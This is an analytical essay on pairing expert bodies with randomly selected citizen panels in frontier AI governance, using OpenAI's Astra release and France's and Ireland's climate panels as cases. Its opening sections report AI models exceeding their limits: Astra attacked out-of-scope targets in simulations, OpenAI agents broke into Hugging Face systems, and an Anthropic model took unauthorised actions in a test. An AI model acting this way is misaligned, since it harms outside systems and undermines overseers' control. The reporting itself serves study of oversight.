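# Combining expert bodies and randomly selected citizen panels in frontier AI governance

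## Why pair experts with randomly selected citizens, and for which AI decisions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Some decisions about it depend on technical evidence and others on how much risk a society will accept. Most depend on both, which is the reason for pairing an expert body with a citizen panel. Members of an expert body are chosen for their knowledge, and they assess evidence or give advice. Members of a citizen panel are ordinary people picked by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A hybrid design gives both bodies a defined part in one decision. Public authorities have tried versions of it in climate policy and drug funding, and there are now proposals to use it for frontier AI.

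### One release decision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

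On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. It also judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users got it over the following days. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

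Part of this decision was technical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws published more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. It also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden help with hacking, against 59% for Sol. Other people can check or contest these measurements, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did, in effect, contest one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models in simulated tests. In OpenAI's own simulations, Sol had tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests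 and Astra in none. Both organisations ran these tests without the protective filters on hacking, but they used different scenarios, and more testing could in principle explain the gap.

Testing cannot settle whether 91.5% is enough. OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including the work of defenders who look for flaws in order to fix them. Someone has to decide how much of that loss to accept for how much protection, how much damage counts as "severe", and who should get the strongest version first. A hospital's network manager and a seller of security tools could agree on every test result and still disagree on these questions.

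### Five kinds of decision, and who takes them

Decisions other than release also involve both parts. The table lists five kinds of decision, with an example of each part.

| Decision | A question for evidence | A question that evidence leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing capability | Can the model break into a well-defended network unaided? | Which dangers deserve testing first? |
| Setting a threshold (the level of risk or cost above which something must stop) | What harm could a model at this level do, and how often? | How much of that harm is tolerable, and in exchange for what? |
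| Approving or pausing | Do the safeguards work as well as the developer expects? | Do the benefits justify the risk that remains? |
| Responding to an emergency | What is the model doing, and has it reached outside systems? | Should work stop before anyone is sure? |
| Reviewing conduct afterwards | Did the developer follow its own rules? | Were the rules good enough, and what should a breach cost? |

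Approval also covers companies' internal use of unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work and that it had no plans to sell (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In a Brennan Center for Justice brief, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover such risky internal uses too.

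As of December 2026, developers make nearly all of these decisions, with outsiders supplying evidence. Capability testing is the most open of the five. On 1 December, AISI, a government body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a trial of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Independent evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models or inspect a developer's safety practice, also work inside some companies. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

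Thresholds come mostly from the companies' own safety frameworks, though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks them to state criteria for accepting risk and to add a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that these margins are often missing in practice and that methods for judging a model's total risk remain underdeveloped. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the company's 2026 framework, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to self-set limits, complaining that Anthropic both promises to make a good argument for safety and decides what a good argument is.

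Pausing follows the same pattern. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its latest model. No specific incident had prompted it, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had held back new releases until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait longer "if we are not satisfied" by January. The "we" is the company. (In the same essay Amodei asked for compulsory testing and for legal powers to block training, but those are proposals.)

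In an emergency there is hardly time to consult anyone but experts. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic also paused training for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during an AISI test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) has since set a rule for such emergencies. When the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they should pause the activity.

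Governments have so far relied largely on voluntary commitments. In August the White House completed a framework for voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot see what it treats as dangerous (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). To have their conduct reviewed, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. No deadline has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The American government has intervened more forcefully at least once. The Next Web's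 June 2026 timeline recounts that Anthropic released a model it had earlier withheld and then "watched the White House shut it all down".

Binding law is more limited. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their largest risks. A California statute in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but lets them decide how much risk to accept. None of these arrangements gives ordinary citizens a role in decisions.

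### How a lottery fills a panel

Sortition is the choice of a body's members by lottery, usually with an adjustment so that the group resembles the population. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how organisers invite a large random sample of residents, pool those who accept, and draw the panel from that pool under demographic quotas. The quotas are needed because people accept at different rates, and volunteers tend to be older and better educated than their neighbours.

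To see what the adjustment does, suppose organisers want a panel of 50 and 400 people answer their letters. Graduates are 30% of the population but 60% of the volunteers, so 240 volunteers have a degree and 160 do not.

A plain lottery gives every volunteer the same chance, 50 in 400, or 12.5%. Graduates then win about 30 of the 50 seats. Luck moves that number around, but in roughly 19 draws out of 20 it stays between 24 and 36, so chance will practically never deliver the 15 seats that match their share of the population. Quotas fix the result in advance: 15 seats for graduates, 35 for everyone else. A graduate volunteer's chance falls to 15 in 240, about 6%, while a volunteer without a degree has 35 chances in 160, about 22%. The general rule for a single trait is short:

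*chance of a seat = (seats ÷ volunteers) × (group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the volunteers)*

For graduates that is 12.5% × 30/60, and for the others 12.5% × 70/40.

The quota gives graduates and non-graduates equal chances of a seat before anyone opens an invitation letter. In a country of a million adults, 15 seats for 300,000 graduates is one seat per 20,000 people, and 35 seats for the other 700,000 is the same rate. Among volunteers, the quota is unfair to graduates, because it cancels out their higher reply rate.

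Real panels set quotas on several traits at once, so the calculation can no longer be done by hand. Nobody knows a fast general method even for finding out whether any panel in the pool meets every quota. Software handles this by choosing a lottery over whole panels instead of over people. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gölz, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) showed that the algorithms then in use guaranteed volunteers no minimum chance of selection, so someone with an awkward combination of traits might have almost none. Later algorithms make the chances as equal as the quotas allow. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, prefer to make the draw as random as possible within the quotas, which leaves organisers no discretion that could look like bias.

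Some faults remain whichever algorithm is used. Quotas on single traits do not protect combinations of them. If the invented panel also had a quota of 25 women, all 15 graduates could still be men without breaking either quota. Ebadian and Micha (2024) explain in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* that adding a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible because the combinations multiply. Five traits with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, far more than 50 seats can cover.

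The other fault, which is harder to see, is that people who reply to the invitation differ from those who don't, even within the same quota group. Suppose the organisers had posted 10,000 letters, 7,000 of them to people without degrees, and only 160 of those 7,000 (2.3%) had replied. The panel would have the right number of non-graduates, but all 35 would come from those 160, so it would overrepresent whatever made them reply, such as free weekends, confidence in public or strong feelings about AI. Organisers can also set quotas on attitudes, but only on attitudes they have thought to ask about and can measure in the population.

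### What a panel does

Once selected, a citizen panel usually works in four phases. Members first read briefing material to learn about the subject. They then question witnesses, including specialists, advocates and people whom the decision affects. Next they deliberate, mostly in small groups with a facilitator, weighing trade-offs and drafting proposals. Finally they vote on the drafts, often one recommendation at a time. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review is a compact version, in which a small panel studies a measure that is about to go to a public vote, hears advocates and experts, deliberates, and writes a statement for the state's voters. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence of learning and discussion before joint recommendations, and suggests using it to decide on a population's behalf whether companies may train AI on that population's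 data.

Governments have used citizen panels outside AI. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, published by DemocracyNext, which promotes such panels, cites an OECD database with 733 of them between 1986 and October 2023. That count doesn't measure how well the panels worked.

### Legitimacy and decision quality

People who defend citizen panels usually claim that the panels make decisions more legitimate, better, or both. These are separate claims, and legitimacy itself has two senses. Normative legitimacy is a body's right to decide for others, and political theorists disagree about where that right comes from. Perceived legitimacy is people's willingness to accept the body's decisions, including ones they dislike, which researchers can study with surveys and experiments.

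A carefully drawn panel may have a good claim to decide but lack public acceptance because nobody has heard of it. The public may also trust a popular company that has no right to set risks for people who never agreed to them. The polls that DemocracyNext cites concern perceived legitimacy. In a 2020 Pew survey of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, an average of 77% thought it important that governments create citizen assemblies. That is encouraging for panels, but respondents were judging the idea of an assembly, which is easier than accepting a decision that goes against them.

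Decision quality is how well a decision fits the evidence, is reasoned, can be carried out and achieves its stated aim. A decision can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. For example, pausing a dangerous model may fit the evidence but fail in its aim if a competitor releases a similar model a month later.

### Experts for facts, citizens for values

The case for hybrid designs often rests on the rule that experts should handle facts and citizens should handle values. The rule is appealing because few members of the public can judge whether a chain of software exploits would work, and knowing how exploits work doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

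AI experts also do not resemble the people who bear the risk. Among the 272 specialists who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international study of which AI risks matter most, 26% were women. Of those who gave a region, 43% were in North America and about 1% in Africa. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that in the United States, elected representatives, regulators and experts together decided how much risk was acceptable in older safety-critical technologies, whereas for AI the technologists are deciding this themselves.

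Experts also disagree with one another, and not always over evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI specialists, found two outlooks, one treating AI as an uncontrollable agent and the other as a controllable tool, which correlated with views on how soon to build more powerful systems. A citizen panel might judge between these outlooks more fairly than whichever group happens to hold the expert seats. But the survey also gives some support for relying on experts. Respondents who had never heard of basic AI safety concepts worried less, so some apparent disagreements over values may come from differences in knowledge.

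The main objection to the rule is what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence is never complete, so anyone assessing a claim may accept a false one or reject a true one. How much evidence to demand therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be. That is a value judgement, and experts must make it as part of their half of the work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which draws on work by the philosopher Heather Douglas, argues that social and political values should influence the standard of evidence where a mistake would do serious social harm.

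Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *H* the harm from holding back a safe one. The expected harm is *pL* from releasing the model and (1 − *p*)*H* from holding it back, so holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *L*). Someone who thinks a wrongful release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful delay will hold the model back at any probability above 1%. Someone who thinks it is four times as bad will hold it back only above 20%. If experts estimate the probability at 5%, the first person will stop the release and the second will allow it. If the experts report only that the model is "safe", they have already decided whose weighing of the two harms to use.

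OpenAI's conduct in 2026 illustrates this choice. In August it treated "cannot rule out" as enough to trigger restrictions, a cautious standard that requires little proof of danger. Its 30-minute rule likewise puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A company whose engineers had the same logs could just as well require proof that an alarm was real before stopping anything.

Testing cannot get round this. If a model behaves well in *n* independent trials with no failures, a tester can say, by the usual statistical convention, with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly concludes, by a separate argument, that no test of feasible size can certify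 a model below a certain failure rate, so other kinds of evidence are needed. Test results also cannot determine when to stop testing or whether 95% confidence is enough, so someone has to decide.

Defenders of the rule reply that experts can report probabilities, with their uncertainty, and leave others to decide what risks to accept. This helps a good deal, and would have been enough in the example above. But it does not remove the problem, because experts must still choose which dangers to test for, which scenarios to simulate and when an estimate is reliable enough to report. Estimates for frontier AI are often unreliable, which is one reason *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

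The rule is therefore useful as a rough division of labour, but not as a strict boundary. Citizens who judge acceptable risk need some say over how much proof to demand, and they need experts to tell them how much delay, expense or harm each standard would cause. This dependence on experts is risky because a panel can only weigh what it hears, so whoever picks the witnesses may have settled the outcome before the members meet.

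### Four questions about authority

This is why the label "hybrid" says little about a design. What matters is its division of authority, which comes down to four questions:

1. Who frames the question?
2. Who chooses the evidence?
3. Who sets the acceptable level of risk or cost?
4. Who takes the final decision?

Framing comes first because it can rule out answers. A panel asked how a company should release a model cannot easily reply that it should not. Usually the authority that sets up a panel also writes its question, though the permanent citizens' council in the German-speaking community of Belgium can set its own agenda. The choice of evidence covers briefing papers, witnesses and the tests that experts decide to run. Inductive risk matters in the third question, because an acceptable level of risk means little without a standard of proof. On the fourth, the main distinction is between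 advice, which the recipient may ignore, and a binding decision, which the recipient must carry out.

For the release of Astra, OpenAI framed the question as whether the model met the company's own definition of Critical and whether its safeguards were sufficient under the company's own framework. OpenAI also set the level of acceptable risk and took the final decision. Outsiders contributed only to the evidence, most of which OpenAI chose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, includes evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory.

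## France's Citizens' Convention for Climate

The Citizens' Convention for Climate (*Convention citoyenne pour le climat*) brought together 150 randomly selected French people in Paris between October 2019 and June 2020 to work out how the country should cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Several groups of experts worked alongside them, so the convention combined experts and citizens on a national scale. Its members produced 149 proposals. Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), which draws on the work of a group of 30 social scientists who attended the sessions and surveyed the members.

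The Convention grew out of the Gilets Jaunes (Yellow Vests) protests, which a planned rise in the carbon tax helped set off in November 2018. Supporters of the protests saw the government's measures as unfair to the poor. In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced the Convention and promised to pass its proposals on "without filter" to a referendum, Parliament or the government. In a July 2019 letter, the Prime Minister asked for measures that would cut emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

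The organisers generated 300,000 phone numbers at random, reached 11,400 people and picked 190 to fill quotas for age, gender, education, region, type of settlement and job. They set no quota for attitudes to climate change. Some of those picked never came and others dropped out, and the official number of participants was 159. The members' general political views were close to those of the public, but they worried more about the environment and trusted other people more than the public did.

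Seven three-day sessions followed. The organisers randomly assigned members to five groups, covering housing, work and production, transport, food, and consumption. Each group questioned experts, debated and drafted proposals. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the drafts, technical experts assessed them, and lawyers reworded them. Members then took up the revised text at the next session. A transport strike and then the Covid lockdown delayed the end by four months. The total cost was €6.7 million.

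### What each group of experts did

The governance committee ran the Convention. The Prime Minister named the committee's two chairs, Thierry Pech and Laurence Tubiana, both from think tanks, and they appointed 13 others from think tanks, trade unions, businesses and universities. Two members of the Convention also sat on the committee, with different members taking these seats between sessions. The committee set the agenda, invited most of the witnesses and wrote the voting rules. It also chose the five themes and built them around energy demand, so the Convention discussed little about energy supply, including the future of nuclear power.

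The technical support group had 19 specialists in policy, business, economics and sociology. They answered questions, commented on drafts and rated each measure's likely effect on emissions as low, medium or high. The convention's members received these ratings only days before the final vote. Nobody had added them up, so members voted without knowing whether their package would reach the 40% target. The group estimated the cost at about €6 billion a year.

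The Convention had a legal committee of six lawyers because of the President's promise. A proposal could go straight to Parliament or into a decree only if it was already written as legal text. Giraudet and colleagues know of no earlier citizen panel with such a committee. Turning a proposal into legal text means deciding who is liable, from when and with what penalty, and a lawyer can easily change the proposal unintentionally while settling these points. Members could therefore strike out wording that departed from their intentions, and they rejected five of 95 legal texts.

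More than a hundred invited witnesses supplied most of the background knowledge. The governance committee did not always explain why it had invited someone, and it did not consistently separate academics from advocates. It did not answer some of the members' requests for witnesses. When several witnesses spoke on one subject, they took turns and had no opportunity to challenge each other's evidence.

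### How far the experts shaped the proposals

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that members generally chose the ideas and that experts then turned them into detailed proposals. The experts' influence varied by subject. Measures on buildings and on the EU's farm policy strongly reflected expert views, while others, such as a lower motorway speed limit, differed noticeably from what most experts had suggested. Proposals for a new crime of "ecocide" and for changes to the constitution went beyond what the Prime Minister had asked for.

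The researchers also saw some experts overstep by pushing for particular measures or dismissing others. Facilitators sometimes, but not always, stepped in to protect the citizens' view. One co-chair of the governance committee spoke as an expert, and some committee members told the citizens what they thought of particular measures.

The clearest case of members resisting the organisers concerned the carbon tax. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported a higher tax. At the second, a few members interrupted economists who were presenting the arguments for and against, protesting that they were not there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. The subject never came back, and at the last session 57% of those voting favoured a five-year moratorium before any discussion of an increase. The episode shows that members were independent of the organisers,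 but also that a few angry people could end a discussion to which most of their colleagues had been open. The observers' survey also played a part, because one member held up one of its questions as proof of a hidden agenda. The observers later agreed that a few questions could look biased, and reworded them.

In a survey at the final session, 92% of respondents named the invited experts among their most important sources, and 74% named the technical group. Respondents mostly credited experts with helping them clarify their own intentions, and much less often with proposing measures they had not thought of. But only about 65 people answered, and people can report who helped them more easily than they can notice who steered them. The members' rejection of the carbon tax is better evidence of their independence. However, they could only show this independence on topics put before them, and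 nuclear power was hardly on the agenda.

Members approved 43 of 44 blocks of measures, nearly all with at least 85% of the vote. They rejected a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours, and the motorway speed limit passed with only 60%. The large majorities are weaker evidence of support than they seem, because a member who disliked one measure had to vote down a whole block to stop it, and each member had helped to draft only about a fifth of the measures. Terra Nova's *Citizen’s Climate Convention* (2020) defends the heavy use of experts by arguing that citizens would otherwise be under-informed. That argument is reasonable, but Terra Nova is the think tank of Pech, the convention's co-chair.

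### The promise to pass the proposals on "without filter"

On 29 June 2020 Macron received the members at the Élysée Palace and accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He refused the other three using what he called "jokers". He argued that changing the constitution's preamble would place nature above people's liberties, and that a 4% tax on dividends would hurt French competitiveness. He compared the proposed motorway speed limit to the lower limit on country roads that had contributed to the Gilets Jaunes protests. Giraudet and colleagues treat the jokers as the first breach of the promise, but the consultancy Carbone 4 describes them as an exception that Macron had reserved for himself.

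The convention's proposals changed more afterwards. From autumn 2020, ministries put some into decrees and rewrote others as a single climate and resilience bill. The government consulted members in several meetings, one of them with Macron, but kept control of the text. *What went wrong with the French climate convention* reports that lobbyists also took part in these negotiations, and that many proposals were dropped or weakened during them. The government submitted the bill on 10 February 2021. Deputies tabled more than 7,000 amendments, and the two houses agreed on a final law on 20 July. Macron's plan for a referendum on adding climate and biodiversity to Article 1 of the constitution failed because it lacked support in Parliament.

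In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021), Dimitri Courant calls the episode a cautionary tale about a state making a promise it cannot keep. It is true that the proposals' passage into law could not be promised by a president, who cannot commit deputies to a vote. But the promise was only to send the proposals to Parliament, so Parliament's changes did not break it. The government could have kept the promise, but broke it by rewriting the proposals first.

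### How many proposals survived

Published counts of how many of the Convention's proposals were adopted range from nearly all to less than half. The environmental news site Natura Sciences reported the government's own figures. *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2021), by the campaign group Extinction Rebellion UK, counts only proposals in the bill. Carbone 4 counted after the final law was passed. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) examines the longer-term results.

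| Count | What it covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government, via Natura Sciences | Bill, budget, decrees and work under way, early 2021 | 75 implemented, 71 under way |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | Bill only, June 2021 | 46 included, 17 of them partially |
| *What went wrong with the French climate convention* | Bill and executive measures | 10% unchanged, 37% modified, 53% rejected |
| Carbone 4 | After the final law | 18 as written, 105 partially, 26 not at all |
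| Averchenkova and colleagues | Longer-term policy impact, published 2025 | 20% implemented, 51% implemented in modified form |

The government's two figures add up to 146, the number of proposals that Macron had not refused. Its method could not show a proposal as dropped, because it counted anything officials were still working on as under way. The other counts differ partly because they cover different laws and dates. They are closer on the share of proposals that survived intact, which is 10% in one count, 12% in Carbone 4's and 20% in the latest.

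Most of the disagreement is about proposals that the government changed. For example, the members asked for a carbon score on all products and services, and the bill made this part of a broader environmental label. The Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Tableau du Groupe d’appui* (2021), the technical group's review of what became of each proposal, comments favourably on this change because a broader label does not sacrifice other environmental concerns to carbon. The High Council on Climate, an expert body that advises the French government, found that the same article of the bill did not guarantee that any product would have to carry the label. The proposal could therefore be counted as either adopted or dropped.

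Counting proposals also gives each one the same weight, whatever its effect on emissions. Averchenkova and colleagues report two findings that a total doesn't show: the government preferred proposals based on incentives to those based on regulation, and it responded better to detailed proposals. The second finding suggests that the members' work with the lawyers and technical experts helped, although the detailed proposals may also have been the easier ones to accept.

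In late February 2021 the members met for an eighth session to mark the government's response. The legal committee had compared the bill with its own drafts in the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Analyse juridique PJL* (2021). Members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its follow-up and 2.5 for how far that follow-up would allow France to reach the 40% target fairly. They gave 7.6 to the potential of citizen panels to improve democratic life. About 20 members voted zero on many measures whatever the experts had said about them, which looks like a protest. Without 20 zeros, the average for follow-up would still be only about 4.2.

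### The High Council's opinion on the bill

The same month, the High Council (Haut Conseil pour le climat) published its own assessment, *Avis portant sur le projet de loi Climat et Résilience* (2021). It compared the bill with France's national low-carbon strategy, which sets emissions limits for five-year periods, and declined to judge how much of the Convention's work the bill had taken up. Adopting the Convention's proposals was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test.

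The High Council found that many measures started too late or covered too little. The bill banned domestic flights where a low-carbon alternative took less than two and a half hours, while the members had proposed four hours. The lower limit covered eight routes, which carried 10% of passengers on flights within mainland France, and the High Council called it much too low. The members had also wanted to ban advertising for the highest-emitting products, according to the Réseau Action Climat's *Tableau comparatif* (2021). The bill's ban covered only fossil fuels and left out heavy cars. Another article banned planes that tow advertising banners, which emit about 400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year, compared with 5 million tonnes for all domestic aviation.

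The government said that the bill would help secure between half and two-thirds of the cuts still needed by 2030. The High Council replied that the estimates for individual articles did not support this claim and that the method behind it was not available. Giraudet and colleagues read the opinion as suggesting that the true effect was smaller, but the High Council said only that it could not judge. It also said that the nature of the Convention explained the large number of measures, but not the bill's lack of an overall strategy. This was a criticism of the government, which had to turn the Convention's 149 proposals into one law.

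Deputies heard the citizens and the experts separately. The committee examining the bill questioned members of the Convention on 17 February (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 2*, 2021) and the High Council's president, Corinne Le Quéré, a week later (*Compte rendu n° 5*, 2021). The High Council had strong evidence that the bill was weak, but it could not say how much the rewriting had reduced the expected emissions cuts, because the Convention's members had never received a total for their original package.

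### One proposal, from idea to law

The plan to make people renovate badly insulated homes came from experts, who presented it to the housing group in the first two weekends. The members quickly took it up. After hearing from an agency that worked with low-income families, they added subsidies so that renovation would be free for people who could not afford it.

Near the end of the process, the technical experts gave the group a 34-page text based on its recommendations. Members complained that it was full of bans, fines and penalties they had not discussed. They wanted incentives first and compulsion later, and they were more comfortable compelling institutions than individuals. The experts corrected the text. The final proposal called for compulsory renovation by 2040, and the technical group estimated that renovating the worst homes would cost about €1 billion a year.

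Macron did not veto the proposed general duty to renovate, but the government's bill replaced it with rules for landlords. Landlords could no longer raise the rent on the leakiest homes, known as *passoires thermiques* ("thermal sieves"), and could not let them at all from 2028. The High Council pointed out that these rules missed owner-occupiers, who made up 58% of the people living in such homes in 2018, and did not extend over time to homes with better energy ratings. It recommended a timetable of compulsory renovation up to 2050, which was closer to what the convention's members had asked for.

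Parliament addressed part of this criticism. The final law bans renting out homes in energy class G, the worst, from 2025, class F from 2028 and class E from 2034. It still does not require owner-occupiers to renovate. A tally of the Convention's proposals could fairly list this one as "modified", although its central duty is missing from the law.

### Whether the Convention had a mandate

Critics objected that nobody had elected the 150 members and that voters could not remove them. An article in *La Croix*, reprinted in a Météo-France (2021) press dossier, ran under the headline that a citizens' convention cannot replace the legislator. The members' survey answers give the critics some support. At the first session, only 19% of those surveyed said they would speak for the wider public, while 36% said they would speak for themselves. In a later survey of the public, 74% of those who had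 heard of the Convention doubted that its members were representative.

The members could have answered the objection by asking for a referendum on their proposals, which the Prime Minister's letter allowed. They wanted one on the constitutional changes and on ecocide, but between 60% and 80% voted against referendums on their other measures. Some argued that the public would be less well informed than they were, or would vote for or against Macron rather than on the measures. Others dreaded campaigning. The argument that the public would be less well informed was awkward for the members, because their claim to speak rested on being ordinary citizens.

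Defenders reply that an elected president set up the Convention and that an elected parliament could still reject everything. The dossier also contains the opposite headline from *La Croix*, that the report should have gone forward as it stood. This view is consistent with Parliament's authority, since deputies could have voted down or amended the members' texts. Buge and Vandamme (2022), in *Conflicts of Legitimacies in Representative Institutions*, note that a growing number of scholars treat sortition as another form of representation, alongside elections. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who observed the Convention, thinks the real danger is that purely advisory panels are too weak and can give people the illusion of power, as she argues in DemNext's interview *Politics Without Politicians*.

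The defenders are right that the Convention did not usurp Parliament. Their reply is weaker on who drafts the bill, because most French laws start as government bills, and whoever writes the first version has an advantage over those who can only amend it. The promise offered that advantage, without any legal basis, to people whom voters had not chosen. Terra Nova therefore called for a law to set out general principles for future conventions.

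### Who decided what

The President and the Prime Minister asked the convention how to reach a fixed target fairly. The governance committee narrowed this question by choosing the themes, and the members changed it by dropping the carbon tax and adding constitutional reform.

The governance committee chose most of the evidence. The citizens could ask for witnesses but did not always get them, and the technical group decided how to rate the effects of each measure.

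The Prime Minister's letter set the emissions target, so the members did not decide how much climate risk to accept. They decided which burdens were acceptable in meeting the target and who should bear them. The government and Parliament then revised those judgements. For example, the members proposed banning domestic flights where the train takes less than four hours, and the law reduced that limit to two and a half.

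Despite the promise, the Convention's role was advisory throughout. Macron decided which proposals to accept, the government decided what went into the bill, and Parliament made the final decision on the law.

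## Climate panels and statutory expert councils in Ireland and Britain

Ireland put climate policy to a citizen panel two years before France did, and its leaders made no promises about the result. A committee of politicians reworked the panel's recommendations, and a 2021 law tasked an expert council with proposing limits on national emissions. Britain established its statutory expert adviser, the Climate Change Committee, in 2008, before it used citizen panels on climate. Parliament commissioned the first panel, and the Committee later ran one itself.

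### Ireland's two weekends

The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, approved the Citizens' Assembly in 2016 and gave it five subjects, starting with abortion. The third was "how the State can make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change". This wording presupposed that the state should act on climate change, so members discussed only how. A polling company recruited 99 citizens at random to match the population by age, gender, social class and region, and the judge Mary Laffoy chaired the assembly. The organisers had planned one weekend on climate change, but members asked for a second. Members spent about 26 hours on the subject in autumn 2017 (Citizens' Assembly, 2018).

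Six academics, in fields from climate science to environmental law, formed the expert advisory group. They helped Laffoy draw up the programme and proposed speakers, and a steering group that included elected members approved the speakers. The advisory group's rules excluded people known mainly as advocates and required both sides to appear where experts disagreed. For each of the three sectors discussed (energy, transport and farming), one speaker described its current state and the next described how it would look if Ireland were a leader. Neither was assigned to assess whether leading was worth the cost. Anna Davies, an adviser, and Joseph Curtin, a speaker, also sat on the Climate Change Advisory Council, the government's existing expert body.

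Laffoy, her staff and the advisers drafted the ballot paper from members' suggestions and rewrote it overnight before the vote. Members won some changes on the final morning, such as splitting the question on peat so that they could vote separately on how fast to end subsidies. Some members wanted the state to own all future renewable energy projects, but Laffoy would not put this to a vote because they had heard no evidence on it. The question on taxing farm emissions appeared only that morning, after a talk and discussion the day before. One group asked to vote on the tax separately from the rewards for farmers that came with it, but the advisers defended the combined wording and it stayed.

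Seventy-five members voted. The table gives the results that mattered most later, along with the closest one.

| Recommendation | For | Against | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give an independent body new powers over climate policy | 73 | 2 | 97% |
| Willing to pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, with conditions | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| Tax farm emissions and reward farmers who store carbon | 65 | 8 | 89% |
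| Spend at least twice as much on public transport as on new roads | 68 | 6 | 92% |
| End peat subsidies | 73 | 2 | 97% |
| End them over five years (for) or immediately (against) | 45 | 29 | 61% |

The other questions, on subjects such as electric cars and food waste, all passed with at least 93%. In *Deepening Public Engagement on Climate Change*, Devaney, Torney and colleagues (2020) describe the package as significantly more radical than many had expected. Torney was one of the six advisers, so the authors are partly judging their own work.

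The 80% of members who supported higher carbon taxes said they would be willing to pay them if the money went only to the transition, the 400,000 poorest households were exempt, and the taxes rose year by year. Laffoy removed a question in an earlier draft about how much members would pay, so the vote shows support for a higher tax in principle but not for a particular rate.

### From recommendations to a law

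On the day the Citizens’ Assembly report came out, the campaign coalition Stop Climate Chaos demanded a dedicated parliamentary committee to examine it (*Citizens’ Assembly report a mandate for revolutionising Ireland’s climate policy*, 2018). The Oireachtas set one up in July 2018, with members from all the main parties, and it reported in March 2019.

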